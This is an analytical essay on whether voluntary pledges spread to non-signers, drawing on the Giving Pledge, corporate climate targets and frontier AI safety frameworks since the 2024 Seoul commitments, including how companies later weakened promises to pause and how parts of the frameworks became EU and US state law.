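Feeney influenced the Giving Pledge while he was still outside it. His giving during his lifetime helped inspire the founders, and he told Gates to ask people to give as much as possible while alive, not just half. He at first declined to sign because he had already given most of his money away, but he joined later, partly to press other donors to give sooner.

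Some of the people closest to signers did not sign. Charlie Munger, Buffett's longtime business partner, declined to join, saying that the retailer Costco did more for civilization than the Rockefeller Foundation. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos has not signed, though his former wife, MacKenzie Scott, did in 2019. She gave away $7.2 billion in 2025 alone, which Angelo notes is more than Forbes estimates Bezos has given in his life. The comparison is unusually close because both fortunes came from Amazon shares. But Scott may have signed because she already wanted to give, and her example evidently didn't persuade Bezos to match her.

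Other non-signers have made large gifts or promises on their own terms. Michael and Susan Dell gave $6 billion towards investment accounts for American children. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had not signed by March 2026, but he and his co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, in a pledge that the company's filing calls voluntary and revocable (Sataua (2026), *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). These commitments differ too much from the Giving Pledge to suggest that it caused them.

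Munger's remark about Costco and Musk's claim that his businesses "are philanthropy" may be the kind of excuses that Finnemore and Sikkink treat as signs of a norm. But Americans expected rich people to give long before the pledge began in 2010, so the excuses don't show that it strengthened that expectation.

No published study appears to compare what signers and similar non-signers gave before and after the pledge began. *The Charity of the Extremely Wealthy* (Coupe and Monteiro, 2016) comes closest. It found that billionaires who made their own money were more likely than heirs both to sign and to appear on lists of the biggest donors, so a direct comparison between signers and non-signers is misleading.

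National totals are weak evidence either way. American giving by individuals, foundations and businesses was about 2% of gross domestic product in 2019, as it had been for decades. The effect of a new norm among billionaires could be too small to show up in that figure, or their extra gifts could have offset a decline in giving by people with less money.

As of 2019, the Gates Foundation, which runs the pledge, had never formally evaluated it. Gates said soon after the launch that nobody would ever be able to measure how much more people gave because of the group. But the founders know whom they invited, when, and who refused, so researchers with that information could compare those who refused with equally rich people who were never invited. If giving rose after the invitation only among those who refused, that would be evidence that the pledge had influenced people who never signed it.

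## Corporate climate targets and the pressure on suppliers and competitors

Nobody has made that comparison for billionaires, but researchers have come close with corporate climate targets. In one experiment, they randomly chose which companies would receive a letter asking them to set a target, then counted how many committed to one. Other studies follow suppliers that had made no promise but whose customers had promised to cut emissions. Climate targets offer better measurements of pressure on outsiders than any other voluntary pledge.

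### How a company sets a target

Companies that want outside approval for a climate target usually go to the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a nonprofit that checks whether targets fit the goals of the Paris climate agreement. According to *The Impact of Climate Engagement* (Heeb and Kölbel, 2024), a company first sends the SBTi a letter committing to set a target. It then has 24 months to develop the target, submit it for approval and publish it. If it misses the deadline, the SBTi marks the company as "removed" on a public register.

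Under the criteria in force when their experiment began in 2022, a company had to count its direct emissions (Scope 1) and those from the energy it bought (Scope 2). It also had to count emissions elsewhere in its value chain (Scope 3), such as those of its suppliers, if they made up more than 40% of the total. The first target had to fall due in 5 to 10 years and cut emissions by at least 4.2% a year, or 42% over a decade if each cut is measured against the starting level. A company could instead set a target for emissions relative to its output or sales, in line with a path for its industry.

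The number of companies with approved targets rose from about 4,200 in 2023 to about 7,200 in early 2025 and passed 10,000 in January 2026, according to ESG Today's *SBTi Passes 10,000 Companies with Validated Science-Based Climate Targets*.

Promises to reach net zero, which commit a company to remove or offset whatever it still emits, spread even faster. *Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) found that 70 of 1,972 large companies had made one in 2019, and 1,236, or 63%, had in 2024. Smaller companies have been slower to set climate targets of any kind. In 2025, 84% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed a climate target, but only 34% of the much broader Russell 3000 did (Tonello, 2026, *Emission Impossible*).

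The spread of corporate climate targets looks much more like a cascade than the Giving Pledge does, but the companies also had reasons to move together that didn't depend on influencing each other. In 2018 the UN's climate science panel reported that the world would need to reach net zero carbon dioxide emissions around mid-century to limit warming to 1.5°C, and many governments then adopted net-zero goals. To find out how much the companies influenced each other, researchers have to look at who pressed whom.

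### Buyers and their suppliers

A company whose emissions come mostly from its suppliers can't meet a Scope 3 target alone. Under the SBTi's *Supplier Engagement Guidance*, it can commit to getting a defined group of suppliers to set their own science-based targets.

Beck and Pedraza (2026), in *Deep and Shallow Decarbonization in Supply Chains*, measured how 11,110 listed suppliers changed after the SBTi first approved a customer's target, and compared this with the change over the same years at 13,285 listed suppliers whose customers never had a target approved. They looked separately at suppliers whose customers had announced a target but not had it approved.

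| Change at the supplier | Customer's target approved: all suppliers | High-emission suppliers | Low-emission suppliers | Customer's target only announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of having an approved target | +3.8 points | +3.6 points | +3.9 points | +0.9 points |
| Emissions per dollar of revenue | −9% | −19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Carbon offsets used, relative to the industry's median emissions | +0.14 | +0.04 | +0.24 | No clear change |

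On average, about 2.5% of suppliers had an approved target, so an increase of 3.8 percentage points is proportionally large. In absolute terms it is small, at about one additional approved target for every 26 suppliers that came under pressure.

The suppliers with the highest emissions per dollar of revenue cut their own emissions. Those that were already fairly clean instead bought carbon offsets, which are credits for emission cuts made elsewhere. Suppliers with climate-committed customers also tended to use offsets with slightly lower quality ratings. Some of the response was therefore symbolic adoption, even when an outside body had checked the customer's promise. When nobody had checked the promise, suppliers announced more targets of their own but did not reduce their emissions per dollar of revenue.

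The 9% figure may be too high. Beck and Pedraza ran a simpler analysis that compares suppliers only with others in the same industry and year, and found that emissions per dollar fell by under 3%, a result that was only marginally significant. They prefer the first method because the simpler one can give wrong estimates when companies come under pressure at different times. But the gap between the two estimates means that industry-wide changes, such as cheaper clean energy, could explain part of the 9%.

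Homroy and Rauf (2023), in *Climate Policies in Supply Chains*, examined 793 mainly North American firms from 2010 to 2020, using the firms' own disclosures. Suppliers were 6 to 8 percentage points more likely to adopt an emissions target once a customer had one. But the suppliers' emissions did not fall significantly, and there was no overall rise in the investment or research spending that might lower them later. Homroy and Rauf counted targets whether or not they had been validated, so these results fit Beck and Pedraza's finding about mere announcements.

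Homroy and Rauf used shareholder campaigns at companies similar to the customer to rule out a shared cause. Such a campaign may push the customer to set a target, but it shouldn't affect the customer's suppliers directly. When customers set targets for this reason, their suppliers became 17 percentage points more likely to set one, which is good evidence that customers influenced what their suppliers promised.

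Bargaining power seems to explain much of this. Suppliers in industries with little competition, whose customers would struggle to replace them, were less likely to follow. *The Spillover Effect of Environmental Actions*, unlike Homroy and Rauf's study, finds that suppliers cut their emissions after customers made net-zero pledges, but it too reports a larger effect where the customer had more power.

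Suppose a supplier makes $4 million a year in profit from one buyer, and cleaner equipment would cost $1 million a year. If the supplier sees a 30% chance that the buyer will leave unless it cleans up, refusing has an expected cost of $1.2 million a year, so it buys the equipment. If the buyer accounted for only $1 million of profit, the expected cost would be $300,000 and the supplier wouldn't buy the equipment.

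Money also affects whether a supplier can keep its promise. Homroy and Rauf found that suppliers with high profit margins did invest more after adopting targets under pressure, although their emissions had not yet fallen. They cite PepsiCo, which offered its potato growers in India technical help and guaranteed prices above the market rate. The growers then used less water and fewer harmful fertilisers.

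Few buyers press their suppliers as hard as they could. According to Just Style's *Businesses unite to lower Scope 3 emissions in supply chains*, only 39% of companies reporting to the disclosure organisation CDP engaged their suppliers on climate, and 0.04% required them to adopt science-based targets.

### Investors and the companies they hold

The randomised experiment tested pressure from investors. A provider of stock market indices wanted the companies in its climate indices to set science-based targets, but it could write to only 300 of them. Heeb and Kölbel drew the 300 at random from 1,227 companies that, according to the SBTi's register, had not committed to a target.

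The index provider's chief executive wrote to each company's chairperson to ask for a commitment by the end of 2022. The chief executive explained that the company would need an approved target to stay in the indices, and that owners of several trillion dollars in assets backed the most ambitious index.

After a year, 63 of the 300 companies that got a letter had committed (21.0%), compared with 146 of the 927 that didn't (15.7%). A gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Both groups faced the same energy prices, news and expected laws, so a shared cause can't explain the gap. This is the clearest evidence in the climate literature that pressure can lead a company with no commitment to make one.

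At the other group's rate, 47 of the 300 companies that were sent letters would have committed anyway, so the letters produced only about 16 of the 63 commitments. If the index provider had written to all the companies and taken credit for every commitment that followed, it would have exaggerated its influence about fourfold.

Companies may also exaggerate the effect of this pressure when they report it themselves. CDP (2021) ran a similar campaign for investors, and 56% of the companies it asked said the campaign had directly influenced their decision.

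The extra commitments were promises to set a target later. By the end of the year, 4.0% of the companies that got a letter had an approved target, compared with 4.5% of those that did not. A year is a short time to get approval, so this doesn't mean the promises were empty. But Heeb and Kölbel warn that the request cost companies little at first and came with a credible threat, and that a request for expensive reforms might fail.

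The letter also had a basis in EU rules, which require providers of these climate indices to give more weight to companies with evidence-based targets. The index provider was therefore partly passing on a legal requirement to companies that the law did not bind directly, many of them American or Japanese.

Heeb and Kölbel left out companies on the target list of Climate Action 100+, a coalition of investors that presses about 170 of the world's largest emitters. Its members managed $68 trillion, so its campaign should be a strong test of investor pressure. Hastreiter (2024), in *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?*, compared companies on the list with others before and after the campaign began and found no evidence that the campaign had improved the targeted companies' climate disclosure.

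It did not reduce their emissions either. An earlier version of the study found more ambitious medium- and long-term targets, but only among companies that the investors may have picked because of what they already knew about them. Hastreiter recognises that investors may succeed mainly with companies that were about to act anyway. Von Stein found the same problem with the IMF's treaty.

Investors can also lose interest. *Climate Risk Engagements* reports that companies became more likely to adopt science-based targets after one of the world's largest institutional investors raised climate risk with them. But that investor has raised it less often since the political backlash against environmental investing.

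### Competitors and neighbours

AI developers that sign a sharing pledge hope to influence their rivals, so the evidence on competitors is the most relevant to them. In *Green links*, Asgharian, Dzieliński and colleagues (2023) used company filings and announcements from 2004 to 2019 to identify which firms regarded each other as competitors, customers or suppliers. They then tested whether a firm's carbon intensity (carbon dioxide emissions per million dollars of revenue) followed a related firm's with a one-year lag.

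Asgharian and colleagues found that a firm's carbon intensity followed that of its competitors. They subtracted the industry average for each year, so a trend common to the whole industry can't explain this. When they compared years in which two firms competed with years in which they didn't, one firm's carbon intensity followed the other's only while they competed, although the difference was only just statistically significant. The result also held when they used new environmental rules in a competitor's home country as a test, rules that a firm based abroad would have had little say over.

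The effect is small. A firm's carbon intensity falls by about 33 tonnes, or 8% of the 418-tonne average, if a competitor's falls by 945 tonnes, a typical spread between firms. But 945 tonnes is more than twice the average firm's intensity. By the same estimate, if an average competitor halved its intensity, the firm would cut its own by less than 2%.

Firms with a large market share responded less to their competitors' actions. That is discouraging for a sharing pledge, because the developer most likely to earn a windfall is also likely to have a large market share. But competitors' actions had the most influence in industries with few firms, like frontier AI. Smaller AI developers may therefore match a leader that shares its wealth, while a leader that has promised nothing can more easily ignore smaller developers' pledges.

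Asgharian and colleagues found no effect of customers on suppliers' carbon intensity after removing industry trends, which is another reason to be careful with Beck and Pedraza's larger estimate. They did find that firms kept up with one another on a broad environmental score that gives credit for policies and targets, whether or not they were competing at the time. Firms seem much more ready to copy what others declare than to match their actual cuts.

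*Governance Externalities of Climate Related Disclosures* suggests that plants cut their emissions after climate-related disclosures began in the same county, especially where residents were richer and better educated. This is probably because local people started to compare the plants. AI companies clustered in the San Francisco Bay Area may face similar local pressure, but a developer in another country would not.

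### Government policy as a shared cause

Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* that government policy makes all these comparisons harder. Suppose two identical firms each emit 100 tonnes. One pays a carbon tax and cuts its emissions to 70 tonnes. The other pays no tax but sets a voluntary target and also cuts to 70. A researcher who overlooks the tax sees that both firms emit the same amount and concludes that the target achieved nothing, when it actually cut emissions by 30 tonnes.

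The opposite error is also possible. A firm that expects a carbon tax to bring its emissions down to 70 can announce 70 as its voluntary target and take credit for reductions the tax caused. Aldy and colleagues find that companies' targets often mirror government goals. The electricity company Constellation Energy made its promise of carbon-free power by 2040 "subject to policy support and technology advancements".

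Of these studies, only Heeb and Kölbel's experiment deals with the problem completely, and it measured promises rather than conduct. Homroy and Rauf's study, which uses shareholder campaigns, comes next closest, but it also measured promises. The evidence that outsiders changed their conduct comes from comparisons over time, in which the effect of a change in policy or technology can still be mistaken for the influence of another company.

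### The targets that fell due in 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examines 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. Of these, 633 (61%) met their targets, 88 (9%) missed them, and 320 (31%) had targets that disappeared without a final result.

In 2017 the airline Finnair said that by 2020 it would cut the intensity of its emissions by 17% from 2013 levels. In 2020 its financial statements did not mention that target, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Instead they contained two new ones, to roughly halve emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

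According to the working-paper version of *Accountability of corporate emissions reduction targets*, the media covered only 3 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Missing a target had no significant effect on share prices, the tone of news coverage, environmental ratings or the number of environmental shareholder proposals. But companies had received better coverage and higher ratings when they first reported setting the targets.

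So companies gained from setting climate targets and lost nothing measurable when they missed them. This weakens the case that public pressure reaches outsiders, because critics who don't notice a broken promise are unlikely to punish a company that never made one. Outsiders may also be more willing to sign, since they can win praise at little risk. A sharing pledge with a distant payment date would have the same weakness, although a missed payment of billions of dollars would be easier to notice than missed emission cuts.

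The true record may be worse than 61%, because the companies had all chosen to report to CDP, and companies that do so may take their targets more seriously than those that don't. Using company documents, Aldy and colleagues found that by 2023, CDP's standard database did not list the targets of more than half of the Russell 3000 firms that had them.

Most net-zero promises fall due around 2050, so nobody can judge yet whether companies will keep them. Dietz and Hastreiter instead tracked companies before and after they made the promise and compared them with similar companies that made none. Emissions fell slightly faster at the companies that promised, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Those companies did improve their more demanding management practices, often starting shortly before the promise. The companies that made no promise were catching up on basic practices.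 The promises may have influenced them, or investors may have started asking every large company for the same things.

In June 2026, the SBTi published a new version of its net-zero standard, with stricter expectations for near-term targets. The earlier version did not settle how companies would carry out their long-term pledges, according to *Intent to integrity* (Hans, 2026).

### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

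In 2021 a group of banks formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with United Nations backing. They promised to cut the emissions they financed through loans and investments to net zero by 2050. The alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

Some American lawmakers argued that membership in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors to coordinate against customers such as oil and gas companies. Large American banks began to leave in late 2024, worried about lawsuits. More banks left after President Trump took office in January 2025, and the departures spread to Canada and beyond. The alliance loosened its requirements, but banks kept leaving. On 3 October 2025 it announced that the remaining members had voted to close it and leave only guidance that banks could use on their own,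 as Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports.

This was a reverse bandwagon of the kind Granovetter described, and it happened much faster than the withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty. A similar group for asset managers suspended its work in January 2025, soon after BlackRock, its largest member, left. That October, the group revised its rules and stopped asking members to aim for net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

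Some banks kept their climate targets after leaving the alliance. By March 2025 Wells Fargo had abandoned its goals for both 2030 and 2050, but the other five major American banks still had theirs, according to the Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, considers those targets too weak and notes that banks kept financing new fossil fuel projects. Singapore's three big banks said they would continue their net-zero plans after the alliance closed, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* (2025).

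In the same year, the number of companies with SBTi-approved targets grew by nearly 40%. National Sustainability News' *STBi targets up 40 per cent in 2025* reports 53% growth in Asia, the fastest of any region. Each company set and submitted its own target, so the targets were harder for opponents to portray as collusion. Many of the companies were also outside the reach of American politicians. The leading AI developers are few, and many are American. If some of them pledged jointly and pressed the others to join, they could be accused of collusion, as the banks were, so separate pledges on similar terms would be safer.

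### The partial move into law

The European Union turned part of the voluntary practice into law. A 2022 directive required large companies to report on their emissions and climate targets, including many companies that would not have done so voluntarily. A second directive, in 2024, would have required the largest companies to adopt plans to align their business with the Paris Agreement.

In December 2025, after companies complained about the burden, the EU's governments and parliament agreed to narrow both directives. Reporting became compulsory only for companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. The second directive would apply only to companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in turnover, and would no longer require a climate plan.

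Aldy and colleagues recount that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a climate disclosure rule in 2024, suspended it almost immediately because of lawsuits, and signalled in May 2026 that it would rescind the rule.

Legislators thus required companies to report emissions, which is cheap. But the EU dropped its duty to plan for deep cuts before it took effect, even though thousands of companies had made voluntary promises by then. When the EU narrowed its rules, it first exempted smaller companies, which were also the least likely to have set targets. A sharing law would at least avoid that problem, since a developer with a windfall would be above any size threshold.

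### Whom a leading AI developer needs

The climate evidence suggests that firms outside a pledge respond when they depend on someone who has made it or wants it made. A parts maker that would lose 40% of its profit if one customer left has to listen to that customer. A leading AI developer has so many customers that few could do it comparable harm by leaving.

An AI developer is the powerful buyer in most of its dealings. If it signed a sharing pledge, it could require its contractors to sign too, and many probably would, but they would be smaller firms with little prospect of a windfall. For a leading developer that had promised nothing to come under similar pressure, its contractors would have to apply it.

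The developer depends on the companies that make its chips and run its data centres. They could refuse to serve it unless it signed the pledge, but they would lose one of their best customers. Asgharian and colleagues found no sign that suppliers influence their customers' environmental performance.

A government could be a more demanding customer. The US government started a pilot programme in 2010 to collect data on its suppliers' greenhouse gas emissions, and a government that buys a lot of AI could similarly ask bidders for a sharing pledge. The contracts might be valuable enough to get a developer to sign today, but probably not to make it pay if it later earned a windfall.

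The index provider's letter suggests that investors could get a promise from some developers by asking, provided the request was easy to meet and the investors could credibly threaten to withhold something. To make the promise last after the developer no longer needed their money, they would have to write it into the terms of their investment, which would give them a contract to enforce. But the promise would reduce the return on their own shares, and few investors have reason to ask for that unless they also represent the public, as a state pension fund or sovereign wealth fund might.

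## Frontier safety frameworks since the 2024 Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies voluntarily promised to publish a frontier safety framework, which is a policy for testing their most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. By July 2026, the European Union and three American states had written parts of that promise into law. The Seoul promise is the closest precedent for a sharing pledge because many of the firms that might earn a windfall signed it.

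### The first policies and the Seoul promise

The nonprofit METR, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023, as it recounts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first such policy that September. It consisted mainly of if-then rules. If a model became able to help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to add specified safeguards against misuse and theft. If it couldn't add them in time, it would pause.

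Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which other companies would introduce similar ones. OpenAI published one in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. Anthropic (2026) credits its own policy with encouraging both.

No law required OpenAI or Google DeepMind to publish a policy, but both did, and both used Anthropic's basic structure, in which each dangerous level of capability triggers stricter safeguards. This is fairly good evidence that one firm's promise can influence firms that have promised nothing. But Anthropic's example was not the only influence, because METR was promoting the same structure and the British government had held the first AI safety summit in November 2023.

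The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. The sixteen signers were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. They had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish a framework.

In its framework, each company had to set its own thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also committed companies "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds, which was potentially the most expensive part of the promise. Companies could change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

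Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, as MLex (2025) reported. That brought the number of signers to 20.

### Who published a framework

| Date | Seoul signers | Companies with a framework |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | None yet | 1 |
| May 2024 | 16 | 3 |
| December 2024 | 16 | 5 |
| March 2025 | 20 | 12 |
| December 2025 | 20 | 12 |

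Of the sixteen original signers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had policies before they signed. Naver published one later in 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI followed around the Paris deadline, though xAI posted only a draft then and finished it in August.

METR's tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists IBM and Samsung as partial cases. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu published nothing. Of the four companies that signed in 2025, Magic and Nvidia had frameworks by March, but the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, did not. In all, 12 of the 20 signers did what they had promised.

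METR's tracker showed the same 12 companies in December 2025. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, still put the count at 12 in early 2026. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still not published a framework by June 2026.

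After the Seoul summit, safety frameworks hardly spread beyond the companies that signed the commitments. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, is the only company on METR's list that published a framework after the summit without having signed, and it signed seven months later. Every other company that published one after the summit had already signed or was signing at about that time. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

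The timing also suggests that the deadline mattered more than imitation. Seven companies published frameworks in the first three months of 2025, and no others did in the next nine. If each new framework had put more pressure on the remaining companies, more should have followed. The deadline seems to have prompted companies that had accepted it, or were about to, to publish, but it gave outsiders no reason to act.

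### Zhipu, DeepSeek and the Chinese commitments

None of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by mid-2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. In December 2024, seventeen other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a similar set of AI Safety Commitments organised by the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance. They pledged to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and deal promptly with any vulnerabilities (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

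DeepSeek signed the Chinese commitments but not the Seoul ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that the two texts use similar language. For instance, both promise red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

The Chinese text appeared seven months after Seoul and uses similar wording, which suggests imitation. Chinese regulators are also unlikely to have been the source of the language about severe risks. As late as August 2026 they were concerned mainly with information security and politically sensitive content, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

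However, a state-backed alliance organised the signing, and seventeen companies signed together instead of following one another. Chinese rules had also required providers of public AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment since August 2023, so a promise to test models before release added little to what the companies already had to do. Most likely, the alliance borrowed from the Seoul text and the companies followed the alliance. If so, a foreign sharing pledge would probably reach Chinese developers only if a body close to the government took it up.

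The alliance's commitments were revised in July 2025, and Zhang and colleagues report that five more companies signed. AI Frontiers notes that DeepSeek was absent from this second round, though the Future of Life Institute still counts it among the signers.

That same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed nonprofit, published a framework written with the consultancy Concordia AI. It sets "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can lead a developer to stop development or withhold a model. The laboratory had not signed at Seoul, but it adopted the same basic structure as Anthropic's policy, in more detail than the alliance's commitments. It meant the framework as a model for companies, but no leading Chinese company had published its own by June 2026.

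Some Chinese companies may be doing more safety work than they publish. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but has not released the results. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages and that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. China was preparing for AI talks with the United States at the time, so it is hard to tell whether these companies were copying foreign rivals or responding to their own government.

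### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meeting every criterion fully would earn 100%. The median score was 18%. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, OpenAI's scored 33% and Cohere's scored lowest at 8%.

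A company that copied the best practice its peers had adopted on each criterion would have scored 51%, so most of the companies could have promised much more without inventing anything, even though the standards are demanding for such a young industry. Many of the frameworks state only that a company "may" take an important step, such as pausing development, rather than committing it to do so.

Early and late adopters differed less than in the Climate Challenge, where late joiners changed little. The five companies with frameworks by the end of 2024 scored 22% on average, and the seven that published in early 2025 scored 17%. Magic and Naver published early but scored only 11% and 10%. G42 published late and came third with 24%, although SaferAI, the organisation of Stelling and colleagues, had helped write its framework.

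These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that it had promised in its draft framework. The model's scores on cyberattack tests also exceeded thresholds in the draft. xAI removed those thresholds from the final framework, which it published the next month.

The Future of Life Institute assessed companies' conduct as well as their documents. Its panel of seven experts gave Anthropic's safety framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. The other four companies had no framework, and signing at Seoul seems to have made no difference to their grades. Zhipu and Alibaba both received a D−, and Mistral and DeepSeek both received an F, though only Zhipu and Mistral had signed.

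### The weakening of promises to pause

By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because its original promise had been the clearest. In version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the company dropped its promise to stop training or deploying a model if it could not keep the risks acceptable.

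Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It had hoped that clear warnings would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such uncertain results persuaded few people. Governments had also moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest security measures without state help.

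Anthropic also gave competition as a reason, arguing that if it slowed down while less careful developers carried on, they could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore divided its policy into measures it will take whatever its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

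Many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to deploy a dangerous model, because breaking it would have damaged the company's reputation.

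They still preferred an honest change to a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to keep. The old promise had also been weaker than it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second, in October 2024, extended this exception to any case where a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. Later that year, Google DeepMind's third version let it weigh the extra risk from a model against the risk that competitors' models already posed. Exceptions based on competitors' behavior may therefore have spread from company to company, much as the frameworks did. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they would support a pause only if developers in several countries, including China, stopped at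 the same time and could verify that the others had stopped.

Under these exceptions, companies with weaker promises influence those with stronger ones. A sharing pledge could fail in the same way if its signers promised to give 10% of their profits "provided that our main competitors do too". A single main competitor that did not join would then release all the signers from their promise.

A competitor's stronger safeguards can still lead a company to strengthen its own. Anthropic's new policy commits it to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective than its own and cost about the same. A similar clause in a sharing pledge could commit a signer to match the most generous competitor, but the cost condition would be much harder to meet because giving more costs a company more.

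### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The law presumes that a model poses such risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A company can show that it complies by signing a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025.

The code draws heavily on the frameworks. It calls for measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. Companies must also prepare a safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office.

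Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed all of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba took no public position. Meta must still show by other means that it meets the same obligations under the AI Act.

Mistral has never published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, but it must now give one to regulators if its models pose systemic risks as defined by the EU AI Act. The law may have led Mistral to write a framework when the pledge did not, but outsiders cannot easily check because the AI Office does not have to publish it.

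### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework covering their thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards, internal governance, use of outside evaluators and response to safety incidents. They must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). When xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their frameworks in 2025, Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes, but California would now require one.

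New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, and Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, follow the same approach. All three states define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

| Rule | Duties that resemble the voluntary frameworks | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Set risk tiers based on capabilities; give a safety framework to regulators | Developers whose models pose systemic risks and are available in the EU |
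| California SB 53 | Publish a framework with thresholds and safeguards, and follow it | Those with annual revenue above $500 million and a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and carry out a similar framework | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Publish a similar framework; submit to independent audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers |

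Illinois was the first state to require annual audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits go beyond what most companies had promised. Stelling and colleagues found that only G42 had firmly committed to annual external audits of its compliance with its whole framework, while Anthropic had promised a roughly annual review of its procedures.

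### Whether the frameworks led to the laws

The laws use some of the frameworks' specific terms, so the frameworks probably helped shape them. METR pairs clauses from the European code and SB 53 with company policy passages that closely resemble them. California also lets developers comply with part of its law by disclosing the required information in the technical reports they already publish with their models, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

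California legislators were already working on SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, when the companies signed the Seoul commitments, so the demand for a law did not come from those commitments. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53 was based on their report and was "much narrower than its predecessor", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Technology companies then lobbied to weaken it further, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

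The frameworks may have made a disclosure law easier to pass by showing that companies could publish such policies. They may also have made disclosure look like an adequate substitute for the stricter rules in SB 1047, though no evidence has emerged that Newsom vetoed that bill because of the Seoul commitments.

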